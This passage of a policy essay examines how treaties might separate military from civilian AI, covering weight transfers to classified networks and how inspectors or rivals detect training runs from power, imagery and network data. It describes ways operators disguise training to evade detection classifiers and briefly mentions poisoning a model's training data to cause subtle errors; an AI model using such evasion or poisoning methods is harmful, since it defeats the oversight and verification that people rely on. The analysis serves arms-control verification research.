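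The draft doesn't classify the data centers themselves as military. Its article on gathering chips into declared sites doesn't require those sites to be far from cities. According to the notes, this is because many are already near cities and a government could probably shut one down without much harm to the neighbors. But Scher and colleagues add that parties to other agreements might prefer "to treat AI data centers as military facilities", because of the security threats they could pose. Such an agreement could still keep command systems away from AI training, but it would be separating two kinds of military facility rather than military sites from civilian ones.

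### What an inspector could establish before the run ends

Foreign inspectors have to judge a training run from the evidence available while it is under way. The most promising test is whether a military controls the run, because control leaves records. Inspectors could examine ownership, leases, funding agreements and the list of people who can start, stop or change the run, and they could interview those people. They might miss a secret clause or a classified contract, so finding no sign of military control would not prove that there was none.

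Checking the training data is harder, though not hopeless. Under the draft treaty, a state would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the data and code before a run began, with a log of who looked at what. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At about six operations per weight for each token, that corresponds to roughly 16 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read at 300 tokens a minute. Software could search for obvious military material, but a billion tokens of intelligence reports would make up less than one part in 10,000 of the total, and the developer could add them later, during fine-tuning.

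A state that trains on classified data would almost certainly refuse such access, even though the draft has rules to protect classified material from disclosure. The refusal may be enough to sort sites, because inspectors could treat a run as military if they may not examine its data, and leave the state to move it to a declared military site.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computing goes into them, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Inspectors could test saved copies during the run, and the draft would let them demand such copies and order a pause if the results were worrying. A test six weeks into a three-month run, for example, might reveal strong hacking skills in time to act, but it might also miss abilities that appear later or that only further training brings out. Inspectors could learn the run's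 planned size much earlier from the developer's declaration, and compare it with the number of chips and the length of the run.

Inspectors can easily ask a developer to state the purpose of a training run and check whether it has told its investors something different. The stated purpose can't establish much else. Inspectors can't check how the model will be used later, apart from any contracts that already exist.

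An agreement could therefore define a training run as civilian if, while it is under way, no defense or intelligence body controls it, inspectors have had access to its data, and it stays within its declared size. The state run would then be military, and the status of the run on government land would depend on the lease. Both commercial runs would be civilian, even though an army licenses one of the resulting models six months later. By then, the inspectors may have left and the chips may be training something else.

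## Separate facilities, shared models

An army that licenses a commercial model needs a copy of the weights, but not the data center that trained it. Distance between a training site and a military site can keep a missile strike on one from damaging the other, but both sites can still run the same model and have the same AI capabilities.

### How easily weights move

Mistral Large 4, which the French developer Mistral (2026) released in autumn 2026, has 1.05 trillion weights. At two bytes (16 bits) each, they take up:

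1.05 × 10^12 weights × 2 bytes = 2.1 × 10^12 bytes, or 2.1 terabytes

That fits on one solid-state drive, small enough to carry in a pocket. Sending the copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link would take 28 minutes at full speed. The owner can also shrink the copy by storing each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality.

| Bits per weight | Size of the copy | Time on a 10-gigabit link | H100s needed to hold it |
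|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 terabytes | 28 minutes | 27 |
| 8 | 1.05 terabytes | 14 minutes | 14 |
| 4 | 0.53 terabytes | 7 minutes | 7 |

The last column assumes 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, and a working service needs somewhat more. Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, but even a model ten times as large as Mistral Large 4 could be sent over the same link in under five hours.

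Running the copy takes little hardware too. Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its weights for any one token, so the Pentagon's "agentic workflows" during the war with Iran would have needed about eleven H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed, compared with about a hundred for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Holding the full-precision weights in memory takes more than eleven chips, but four ordinary eight-chip servers could hold the weights and run the workflows, and they would fit in a secure basement.

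### From a training run to a classified network

In May 2025, OpenAI staff with an armed escort carried the weights of the company's o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The weights were in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory put the model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia accelerators. By late August, Venado was on a classified network, where the three US nuclear weapons laboratories share it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

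OpenAI did not train a special model for this. Its announcement, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, promised "o1 or another o-series model", from the same general-purpose series it was developing for everyone else. Venado has no connection to the wider internet, and once the briefcases had arrived, it could run o3 without OpenAI's data centers.

Moving Venado to the classified network cut off several civilian research projects. According to Vox, this is a big reason Los Alamos planned two new machines, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. The laboratory could still load the same model onto both.

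A model on a classified network can use secret documents without being trained on them. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual method, retrieval. An analyst asks a question, and software searches a library that holds only documents she is cleared to see. The software passes the relevant extracts to the model, which writes an answer from them. The system can then delete the exchange. This process doesn't change the model's weights, so the army's copy can remain identical to the civilian one.

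Training a model on classified data changes its weights. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on such data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the report at length. Training would use a copy of the model in a data center accredited for classified projects. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, though company staff with clearances might see it in rare cases. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon wanted to test the idea first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. MIT Technology Review relied on an unnamed defense official, and the Pentagon didn't comment, so the report is evidence of a plan rather than a working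 program.

A model trained on classified files could give better answers. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* gives the example of a situation that resembles a past event the public never heard about. But anyone who can question the model may be able to extract what it learned. An analyst working on Iraq doesn't need the names of agents in China, but a model trained on both sets of files might reveal them to her. The Pentagon may therefore need separate versions for groups with different clearances, or may decide that it is good enough for a model to retrieve classified files without being trained on them.

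This training needn't be large. Suppose the Pentagon fine-tunes a model like Mistral Large 4 on a billion tokens of intelligence reports, at about six operations per active weight for each token:

6 × 52 × 10^9 weights × 10^9 tokens ≈ 3 × 10^20 operations

The Grok 4 training run took more than a million times as many operations. Adjusting every weight at once takes perhaps 16 bytes of memory per weight, which in this case would require a little over 200 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they would finish in about an hour. Real jobs are less efficient and engineers repeat them, but a cluster of Venado's size could still do this work with far less computation than a frontier run.

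Developers already sell government versions of their models. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini for Government. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data. In its announcement, the Pentagon says ChatGPT Mil offers "a familiar commercial experience" tailored to military users, which sounds like a variant of the public product. The Claude model in Maven was also derived from the public one, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*.

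One delivery of model weights isn't enough, because models quickly become outdated. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models, and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". A military that thinks this way will want new weights several times a year, and each delivery makes it depend on another commercial training run.

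### What comes back

Military use can also shape a developer's next general model. Classified data seems unlikely to return inside fine-tuned weights, though that is the most obvious route. Aalok Mehta, a former head of AI policy at OpenAI and Google, says that a proper setup leaves "very little risk" of the data getting back to OpenAI (*Pentagons plan to feed classified secrets into ai models*, 2026). Security officers also have good reason to keep weights that contain secrets on the classified network.

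Lessons from military use are easier to pass to a developer than data. If analysts find that a model confuses two kinds of missile launcher in satellite images, somebody only has to tell the developer to improve the model's image recognition. The developer can then buy suitable images and train its next general model on them. The Pentagon's trial with commercial satellite images could produce many such lessons, and few of them would involve secrets that prevent sharing.

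Some influence of this kind has already occurred. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that earlier projects with OpenAI improved AI safety and assessed the reasoning of OpenAI's models. A weapons laboratory therefore helped a company understand its commercial products, probably to the public's benefit. Contracts can also influence how models are trained. The Pentagon insists on using models for all lawful purposes, and a developer might find it simplest to train its next model to refuse fewer military requests from any user.

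The boundary is also becoming less clear inside government. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, a War on the Rocks article by the head of the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, describes the Genesis Mission, which links the laboratories' supercomputers and applies AI to classified data. Its aims include general scientific advances and better warhead designs. If the laboratories train one model for both, the version meant for science may be too secret to leave the network.

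### What sharing does to the case for separation

The military and AI developers can use the same model without an attack on AI training disabling military command. If a rival destroys the training site, the copy on the military network keeps running. The victim loses the next version, which is a serious loss over a year, but its commanders can still use the current one right after the attack. However, the military copy must be able to work without the developer's servers. If it has to contact them to check a license or screen requests, they become part of the military system again.

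A corrupted model is more dangerous. If a rival secretly alters the training data so that the model makes subtle mistakes, and the army installs it before anyone notices, the damage reaches the military network without an attack on any military building. When engineers find the cause, leaders may conclude that the rival meant to disable their planning tools all along. Separate buildings do not prevent this. Testing new weights before installing them and keeping the old version ready both help, but testers can miss a well-hidden fault.

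Model sharing does more harm to the claim that protects civilian sites, because a developer could make either of these statements about its training site:

- No military system depends on this site to keep running.
- This site has no military value.

A training site can be free of military computing even while the army uses the developer's models. But the site has military value, at least once the army expects to use the next model trained there. A rival that wants to weaken the army a year from now has a military reason to attack the site, even if no soldier has ever logged in there. Whether that makes it a lawful target depends on the tests discussed in the last section, but supporters of separation should not promise that keeping military users out of a site removes its military value.

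Sharing models between military and civilian facilities harms inspection least, because an inspector who checks the size of a training run doesn't need to know who will use the result. Sharing may even help, because a military that can copy a civilian model has less reason to train its own in a facility that inspectors can't enter.

### Separate model lines

A state could forbid its armed forces from using any model descended from a commercial frontier training run. This is realistic for narrow systems, such as Maven's original computer vision models.

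For general-purpose models, separation would require a second frontier training run under military control. The existing government versions would not qualify, since they appear to share most of their training with the public ones. The military run would need its own chips, data and engineers, and a rival would probably find it more frightening than the commercial run it replaced. It could also leave the armed forces with less advanced models. A single military line would bring back the dependence on one supplier that Michael wants to avoid, unless the state paid for several.

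Even the present arrangement can frustrate users. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is a single anecdote, and the official was mainly complaining about missing features such as agents, but users with that experience will press for the commercial model.

To check the rule, inspectors would have to determine whether a secret model was derived from a commercial one. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so comparing the two models' weights could reveal a simple violation. The military would have to submit its weights for comparison, perhaps on a machine that both states trust. It could still cheat by training a new model on a commercial model's answers, since the two models' weights need not be similar.

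Open-weight models complicate the definition. An army could build its line of models from Mistral Large 4 without dealing with any American developer. Its models would be separate from OpenAI's and Anthropic's but would still depend on a civilian frontier training run. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that the May agreements include Nvidia's open Nemotron models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify on its own.

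### A ban on transferring weights

A ban on transfers would let companies train any model they like, provided that no copy reached the armed forces. Inspectors would have to monitor every route by which the weights could leave the training site, including storage devices carried by staff. They would also have to track the weights afterward, because a developer normally copies a finished model to many data centers to serve its customers, and the armed forces could take a copy from any of them.

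Restricting outgoing traffic could help at a site that only trains models. A billion tokens of text is about 4 gigabytes, and if the site could send out only that much a day, leaking Mistral Large 4 at full precision would take well over a year. But the developer must eventually move the weights out to sell access to them, and inspectors then need to know where every copy went.

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's models suggests how slow enforcement could be. About six months after the Pentagon ordered staff to remove them from national security systems, roughly a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved to other models. The delay probably came from replacing the models rather than finding them. Even so, the Pentagon had full authority over the networks it was searching, and foreign inspectors would not.

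A badly worded ban could make entanglement worse. Fudan University cites a Google spokesperson who described the company's support for national security as API access to its commercial models. With API access, a customer's software sends requests to a model that someone else hosts. If a treaty banned transfers of weights but allowed API access, the armed forces could send their requests to a civilian data center. An attack on that data center would then interrupt military work that would have continued on a local copy.

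The ban fails completely unless it also forbids publishing open-weight models, which any officer can download. Chinese firms distribute many such models, and American companies want to compete with them. *Nvidia's CEO Wants to Support Open AI Models So Bad* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open models. A treaty that ended publication would have to overcome that opposition in Washington, and probably similar opposition in Beijing.

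### One-way transfer

Under a one-way rule, civilian developers could send weights to military sites, but no weights, data or model outputs could return. Secrecy already requires something close to this on American classified networks. A data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction, can enforce the rule on a cable.

The rule would keep classified material out of the training site, so inspectors could examine the site's data and code without seeing military secrets. This would help an agreement that treats a run as civilian only if inspectors have had such access. The site would still have military value, and a rival might object that the rule approves the transfers it fears. The diode would also let a corrupted model through.

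Inspectors would focus on what enters the training site and could leave the military site closed. But the forbidden material may be tiny. A billion tokens of intelligence reports would cross a 10-gigabit link in about three seconds, and a file containing only the changes from fine-tuning can be far smaller than the model. No device can stop an engineer with a clearance from remembering what went wrong on the military side. The rule would have to either cover only files and accept that staff will learn from their customers, or bar staff from working on both sides, which would be expensive when few people can do the work.

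The one-way rule still looks like the most practical of these options, because armies would keep access to good models and security officers already want most of the restrictions. It also works best for open-weight models, since an army can download published weights without telling the developer anything. Inspectors would have no delivery to supervise, but they would still need to check the data used to train the developer's next model.

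## What can be learned about a data center's purpose from outside

A rival that can't send inspectors has to judge a data center from satellite images, power readings, business records and spies. The rival wants to know whether a large data center exists, how much computing power it has, whether it is training a model or serving one, and whether any of the work is military. Each question is harder to answer than the one before it. The entries in this table are judgments, and the reasons for them follow.

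| Source of evidence | Is there a large site? | How much computing? | Training or serving? | Military work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Usually | Roughly | No | No |
| Permits, customs and purchasing records | Often, in open countries | Often | Rarely | Sometimes, if a contract names the site |
| Grid and power data | Yes | Roughly | Sometimes, unless the operator smooths the load | No |
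| Network traffic | Rarely | No | Sometimes, if a run spans several sites | Rarely |
| Electromagnetic emissions | No | No | Perhaps, from a few meters away | No |
| Human and cyber espionage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the source has access and is honest |

### Finding a site and estimating its size

Large data centers are hard to hide because nearly all the electricity that enters them leaves as heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. When Epoch AI's staff read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Identifying data centers can be harder in China, where substations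 often sit inside plain rectangular buildings.

The cooling equipment also gives away the size of the site. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and calculates:

power of the computing hardware ≈ capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two large fans each, which implies 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure. Where Epoch AI had a less direct reference value, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. These results make the method look a little more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI partly tuned the model on the same reference values. Its broader claim,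 that 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4, is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy.

Mistakes can be much larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. There is little public guidance on reading such images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model rather than publishing it.

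Estimating computing capacity from power also requires a guess about the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of computing hardware, equivalent to about 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by late 2028, which is 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt. Guessing the wrong generation of chips could therefore cause a larger error than miscounting the fans.

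These errors hardly affect a judgment about whether a site could host a frontier training run. At 40 percent of peak speed, Omaha could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten weeks, or between seven and fifteen weeks if the estimate of its power is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. But the same errors are far too large for the estimate to reveal military inference. The hundred H100s that could have handled the Pentagon's "agentic workflows" during the war with Iran would draw about 0.12 megawatts with their servers and provide 0.05 percent of Omaha's computing power. The uncertainty in the estimate is several hundred times larger than that share.

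Infrared images can help show that a building is running, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared as promising for finding concealed sites because the heat is difficult to mask. The paper also lists ways to mask it, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

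Written records often contain more information than images do. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and power. Tax agreements, grid operators' announcements and Elon Musk's posts have also supplied figures. For the Stargate site at Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. A government could also use customs records, which might show a surge of chip imports, and bank records of large purchases. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state can get around these checks by making its own chips or buying through shell companies.

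Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Many of the missing sites are probably small or outside the United States rather than secret, and an intelligence agency with its own satellites should find more of them. But more satellites won't show who uses a data center. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative", and says that a data center's rental arrangements are often secret.

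### Why training makes power swing

An H100's power draw falls by 80 percent almost instantly when it stops computing to communicate, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for steadier power supplies. If 50,000 H100s, each drawing 700 watts while computing, do this in step, as they would in a training run, the total falls by:

50,000 × 0.8 × 700 watts = 28 megawatts

If the same chips rose and fell at unrelated times, most of the highs and lows would cancel. Random fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of chips, so the total would vary by something like:

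√50,000 × 0.8 × 700 watts ≈ 0.13 megawatts

Inference is closer to this uncoordinated case because separate groups of chips answer separate requests. The total load therefore mostly follows users' demand over the day.

The main training cycle makes power draw swing once every one to ten seconds, according to Chatterjee (2026), with faster ripples at 5 to 59 cycles a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) adds that all the chips may have to wait while the run saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model.

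Training and inference are harder to tell apart in practice than in the calculation. A job that summarizes millions of documents overnight is inference, but it doesn't follow users' demand. Much of today's post-training also includes inference, because the model writes long answers before the developer adjusts the weights. The swing also depends on the chips having nothing to compute while they communicate, which developers already try to avoid because it wastes expensive hardware.

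### Reading the swings from the grid

A white paper from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, warns that a data center's power demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts in an instant during training, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. A swing of that size should be visible to anyone who can read the meter at the site's substation. A foreign government usually can't, so it would have to steal the data from the utility or try to detect the disturbance elsewhere on the grid, where tracing it to one building is harder.

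Kimpson and colleagues use power-meter readings to test statistically whether a facility is only serving models or has replaced some of that work with an undeclared training run. Training, unlike inference, adds a narrow peak to the power signal at the frequency of the training cycle. Fine-tuning also adds a peak, so a site that legitimately adapts models for customers could be flagged too. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) notes that measurements from the newest data centers aren't public, so the method is difficult to test on real loads for now.

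A training run spread over several campuses might be detectable from a shared pattern in the load at their substations. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes an index of how much of the load variation across N substations follows a single pattern. For four substations, the index is about 1/4 if their loads vary independently and approaches 1 if they rise and fall together. The calculation requires no examples of known training runs, which makes it easier for an outsider to use. But grid control systems typically read each substation only every few seconds, which is too slow to follow a one-second cycle directly. Daily changes in user demand could also make the loads at several sites rise and fall together.

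The more serious problem is that an operator can remove the signal, and has an innocent reason to. With the equipment *EasyRider* proposes, a rack's power can drop by 80 percent while the power drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a software method, a small program that uses extra power on the chips when the training job pauses. On a large training cluster, it completely eliminated the training pulses. Kimpson and colleagues point out that filtering out the frequencies around the training rhythm also removes the evidence, and leaves the rest of the signal looking untouched.

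Regulators are pushing in the same direction. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in May 2026 NERC issued its most serious level of alert about AI training centers, cryptocurrency miners and other large computing loads. E&E News reports that NERC is moving to draft standards. If those standards lead honest operators to smooth their loads, a steady power draw will give no evidence of whether a site is training a model.

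A swing isn't proof of training either. In October 2024, the Texas grid operator recorded a 50-megawatt oscillation at about 23 cycles a second (Yazdanpanah, 2025, *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*). That is within Chatterjee's range for AI training. But the large loads on the Texas grid include cryptocurrency miners as well as data centers, and faulty equipment can also make a load oscillate.

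### Experiments in telling workloads apart

Instruments close to the chips are much better at identifying workloads. Researchers first used them this way to run computing centers more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a minute of readings per job, including utilization, memory, temperature and power, to tell which kind of neural network the job was training. All the jobs were training runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such readings can separate training from inference.

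Two experiments from 2026 tested whether measurements of a chip can reveal what it is computing, which matters for arms control. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements a second from Nvidia chips' built-in sensors to determine whether each chip was training a model. Because an operator could forge or replay a chip's own readings, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second.

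| Experiment | Data | Classes | Best accuracy without disguise | Disguises tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 training jobs on one cluster | 26 kinds of network | 93% | None |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on 9 GPU models, including disguised ones | 2 (training or not) | 100% on GPU models it had seen | 20 families |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one GPU | 3 (training, inference, non-AI) | 97% | 4, in 680 more recordings |

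Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time across their whole collection of runs, including disguised ones. They played both attacker and defender in five rounds, each time inventing new disguises, such as slowing the chip down, mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and then retraining the classifier on them. In the last round, the attacker had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy did not flag the activity, which escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on some of these attacks, the classifier detected between 43 and 87 percent of those left out of the retraining.

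One argument is that the energy training uses gives a verifier an advantage over an evader. Calculating the weight updates takes about twice as much computation as running the model, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as just reading it. An evader can redistribute that energy use but can't eliminate it. The argument is good for a single declared job but seems weaker for a building full of unknown jobs, where three times the energy could also mean three times as many customers.

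Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is easiest to recognize when the chip updates the model's weights, because this step mainly moves data in memory and power use briefly dips. Three of their four ways of disguising training barely worked against a classifier trained on the other disguises. The fourth used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of numbers, and mixed the updates into a stream of ordinary inference. The classifier detected this 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule for detecting the dip raised the rate to at least 98 percent, but they tested the rule on the same kind of disguise that had prompted it.

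Disguise also cut the speed of training by 28 to 69 percent in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. At those speeds, a three-month run would take between four and ten months, which a developer in a race would find hard to accept. LoRA isn't much use for a frontier run anyway, but it is a natural way to adapt a finished model to intelligence reports. The hardest job to detect is therefore close to the one that an armed force would most want to hide.

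None of these experiments is really an outside measurement. Gargiulo and Kulp say theirs can be done without the operator's cooperation, but the probe goes around a cable inside the server, and they acknowledge that it needs physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. None of the three experiments tested a full data center, where one power reading may combine thousands of jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that classifying work from measures such as power is "likely difficult" when a state is trying to evade detection. The 2026 results suggest that this is somewhat pessimistic for sensors next to the chip but about right for a power meter at the site boundary.

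### Network traffic and emissions

The heavy traffic between chips in a training run normally stays inside the building, but a run shared between campuses has to send it over long-distance cables. Suppose two campuses train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and exchange a full set of corrections, at two bytes per weight, every ten seconds:

405 × 10^9 weights × 2 bytes ÷ 10 seconds = 81 gigabytes per second

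That is a continuous rate of about 650 gigabits per second. A site that produced a trillion tokens of text a day would need less than half a gigabit per second to send them out. Encryption hides the traffic's content but not its volume, so a spy agency tapping the right cable could notice the difference.

An outside observer might still misread the traffic it saw. Heavy traffic can also come from companies copying backups and training data between sites, or from video, which takes far more capacity than text. Developers can also reduce training traffic by synchronizing less often. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite experiments on small models that needed around 500 times less communication. It is unclear whether this works at frontier scale, but if it did, the flow in the example would fall to 1.3 gigabits per second. They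 also mention that a developer could add fake internet traffic to make training look like a service with customers. Their own method relies on cloud providers' records, which a foreign government wouldn't have.

Chips also give off faint radio signals as they work. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) detected signals from a consumer GPU running a language model one meter away, through glass. Xiao, Feng and colleagues report recovering the structure of a neural network from several meters away, even through a wall. These attacks target a single computer in an office, whereas a data center has thousands of similar chips in metal racks, all emitting signals at once, and the fence may be hundreds of meters away. A visitor inside the building with a hidden antenna might learn something about the nearest rack.

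### Why military work looks like civilian work

A data center could run a model that counts vehicles in satellite images. A retail analyst might use it to count cars outside shopping centers, and a targeting officer might use it to count trucks at a supply depot. The weights and image size would be the same for both, and the chips would do the same multiplications in the same order. Even a perfect power meter on every chip would show only that both jobs were inference and could not distinguish them.

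*Energon* (2025) found that different transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, leave power traces on a data-center GPU that are distinct enough to help identify them. But even knowing exactly which model is running would reveal little about a data center's purpose, because armed forces use close relatives of the public models and anyone can run an open-weight one.

The computation at a site sometimes hints at its purpose. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier can separate AI from other computing, so a similar one might detect that a supposed AI site was really running physics simulations, as a weapons laboratory does. However, weather forecasters and car designers run them too. Timing could be another hint, if a site became busier whenever an army held an exercise. But military use of a hundred accelerators wouldn't show up in the load of a large site, and during a real crisis, millions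 of civilians asking chatbots about the news would also raise the load.

If an army officer uses a data center to count the trucks in an image of a depot, the job is military because of what the image shows, who requested the count, and the possibility that someone will bomb the trucks. The image and the officer's identity pass through the data center in encrypted form. Any bombing would happen weeks later in another country, and the damage would not reveal which data center counted the trucks. An outside observer therefore has to infer the data center's purpose from its surroundings.

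### Guards, cables, clearances and contracts

Heavy security, such as armed guards and double fences, may reflect the value of a data center's equipment more than the identity of its customer. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Google's Omaha site at $9 billion, and a developer has its own reasons to fear thieves and foreign spies, especially if it keeps secret model weights on site. A lack of visible security doesn't rule out military use either, because the Pentagon's rules can allow Secret equipment in a locked room or cage inside a commercial building, where the only guarded door may be indoors.

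A private cable from a data center to an air base would be better evidence of military use, but it may be hard to find. Banks and AI developers also lease private lines, and a cable that passes a base on a map may not connect to it. Armed forces can also send encrypted traffic over ordinary commercial fiber, so the absence of a private cable doesn't rule out military use.

Public job advertisements sometimes list a security clearance as a requirement. This shows only that some of the staff are allowed to see classified information, and the work may not be military, since cleared engineers also work for civilian agencies. The advertisements may also give the nearest city rather than the building. A company that wanted to hide a military data hall could recruit through its offices elsewhere and transfer people later.

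Contracts are the most specific of these signs when they name a site, but most don't. They can also suggest military work where there is very little. Tang and colleagues acknowledge funding from the US Air Force, and several of them worked for the Air Force or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center. Yet the jobs they labeled used ordinary, publicly available networks for images, language and molecules. A foreign analyst who saw only the funding could easily have put that cluster on a list of military AI sites. Analysts are also likely to miss real military work, because governments classify some contracts and the Pentagon bars its cloud suppliers from disclosing what they do for it.

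### What spies can add

A person inside the company, or an intruder in its computers, could look directly at the customer list. Outsiders can learn about the data and the users only through such a person, so no other outside source could settle whether a job is military.

Information from insiders is the hardest to rely on. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews as unclear, and note that other countries find intelligence hard to verify. A government that learned about a military hall from a spy could rarely show its proof without exposing the spy. As a precedent for whistleblowing, Wasil and colleagues describe three people who shared $83 million in rewards for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. An engineer with a security clearance who told a foreign power about a server hall classified as Secret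 would more likely be imprisoned than rewarded.

Commercial systems are easier to hack than air-gapped classified ones, so hackers may find the army's payroll but miss its targeting software. An intrusion can also do harm, because the victim may mistake spying software for a weapon. James Acton gave this warning about nuclear command systems, and it applies equally to a data center where a rival is only trying to learn which halls to avoid.

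### When half the alarms are false

Suppose an agency combined all these clues into one test for hidden military work, and the test correctly classified 95 percent of the sites that do such work and 95 percent of those that don't. The 95 percent figure is invented, and generous, since none of the experiments above tried to detect military work. Suppose also that 100 of 2,000 sites, or 5 percent, do hidden military work.

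The test flags 95 of the 100 military sites. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 1,900 civilian sites, which is another 95. Half of its 190 alarms are false:

share of alarms that are real = (0.95 × 0.05) ÷ (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common hidden military work is. If only 1 percent of sites do it, the same test produces 19 real alarms and 99 false ones. In an evaluation, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If it did equally well on whole sites, and one site in twenty was secretly training, more than a third of its alarms would still be false.

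A second test helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Another 95 percent test, applied to the 190 flagged sites, would leave about 90 military and 5 civilian ones. But the available clues tend to be misleading at the same sites. A company that is training a valuable model may have armed guards, private cables and cleared staff for the same innocent reason, so checking all three may be no more informative than checking one. A state that hides military work will also try to avoid detection. If disguise cut the first test's detection rate to 50 percent while the false alarms stayed the same, only about a third of its alarms would be real.

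How much this matters depends on how the agency uses the list. An attacker who treated every flagged site as a military target would hit a civilian site half the time. A saboteur who wanted to stop a training run without touching military systems would care more about the 1,810 sites that the test didn't flag, of which only 5 do military work. That low rate is less reassuring for the large commercial campuses worth sabotaging, because a small military hall is easiest to miss there.

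## Checking that a civilian facility does no military work

An owner who cooperates can show inspectors the customer list, the models, the requests themselves and other things that outsiders can only guess at. Suppose a state has declared a data center civilian and wants a rival to believe it. The owner, backed by its government, is the "prover", who must show that the data center does no military work, and the rival is the "verifier". Neither trusts the other, because the prover may be hiding military work and the verifier may be using the inspection to steal model weights.

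### A rule that inspectors can test

No instrument can detect whether a computation is military, so the parties have to agree on something an inspector can check, such as a list of permitted customers, models, data or uses.

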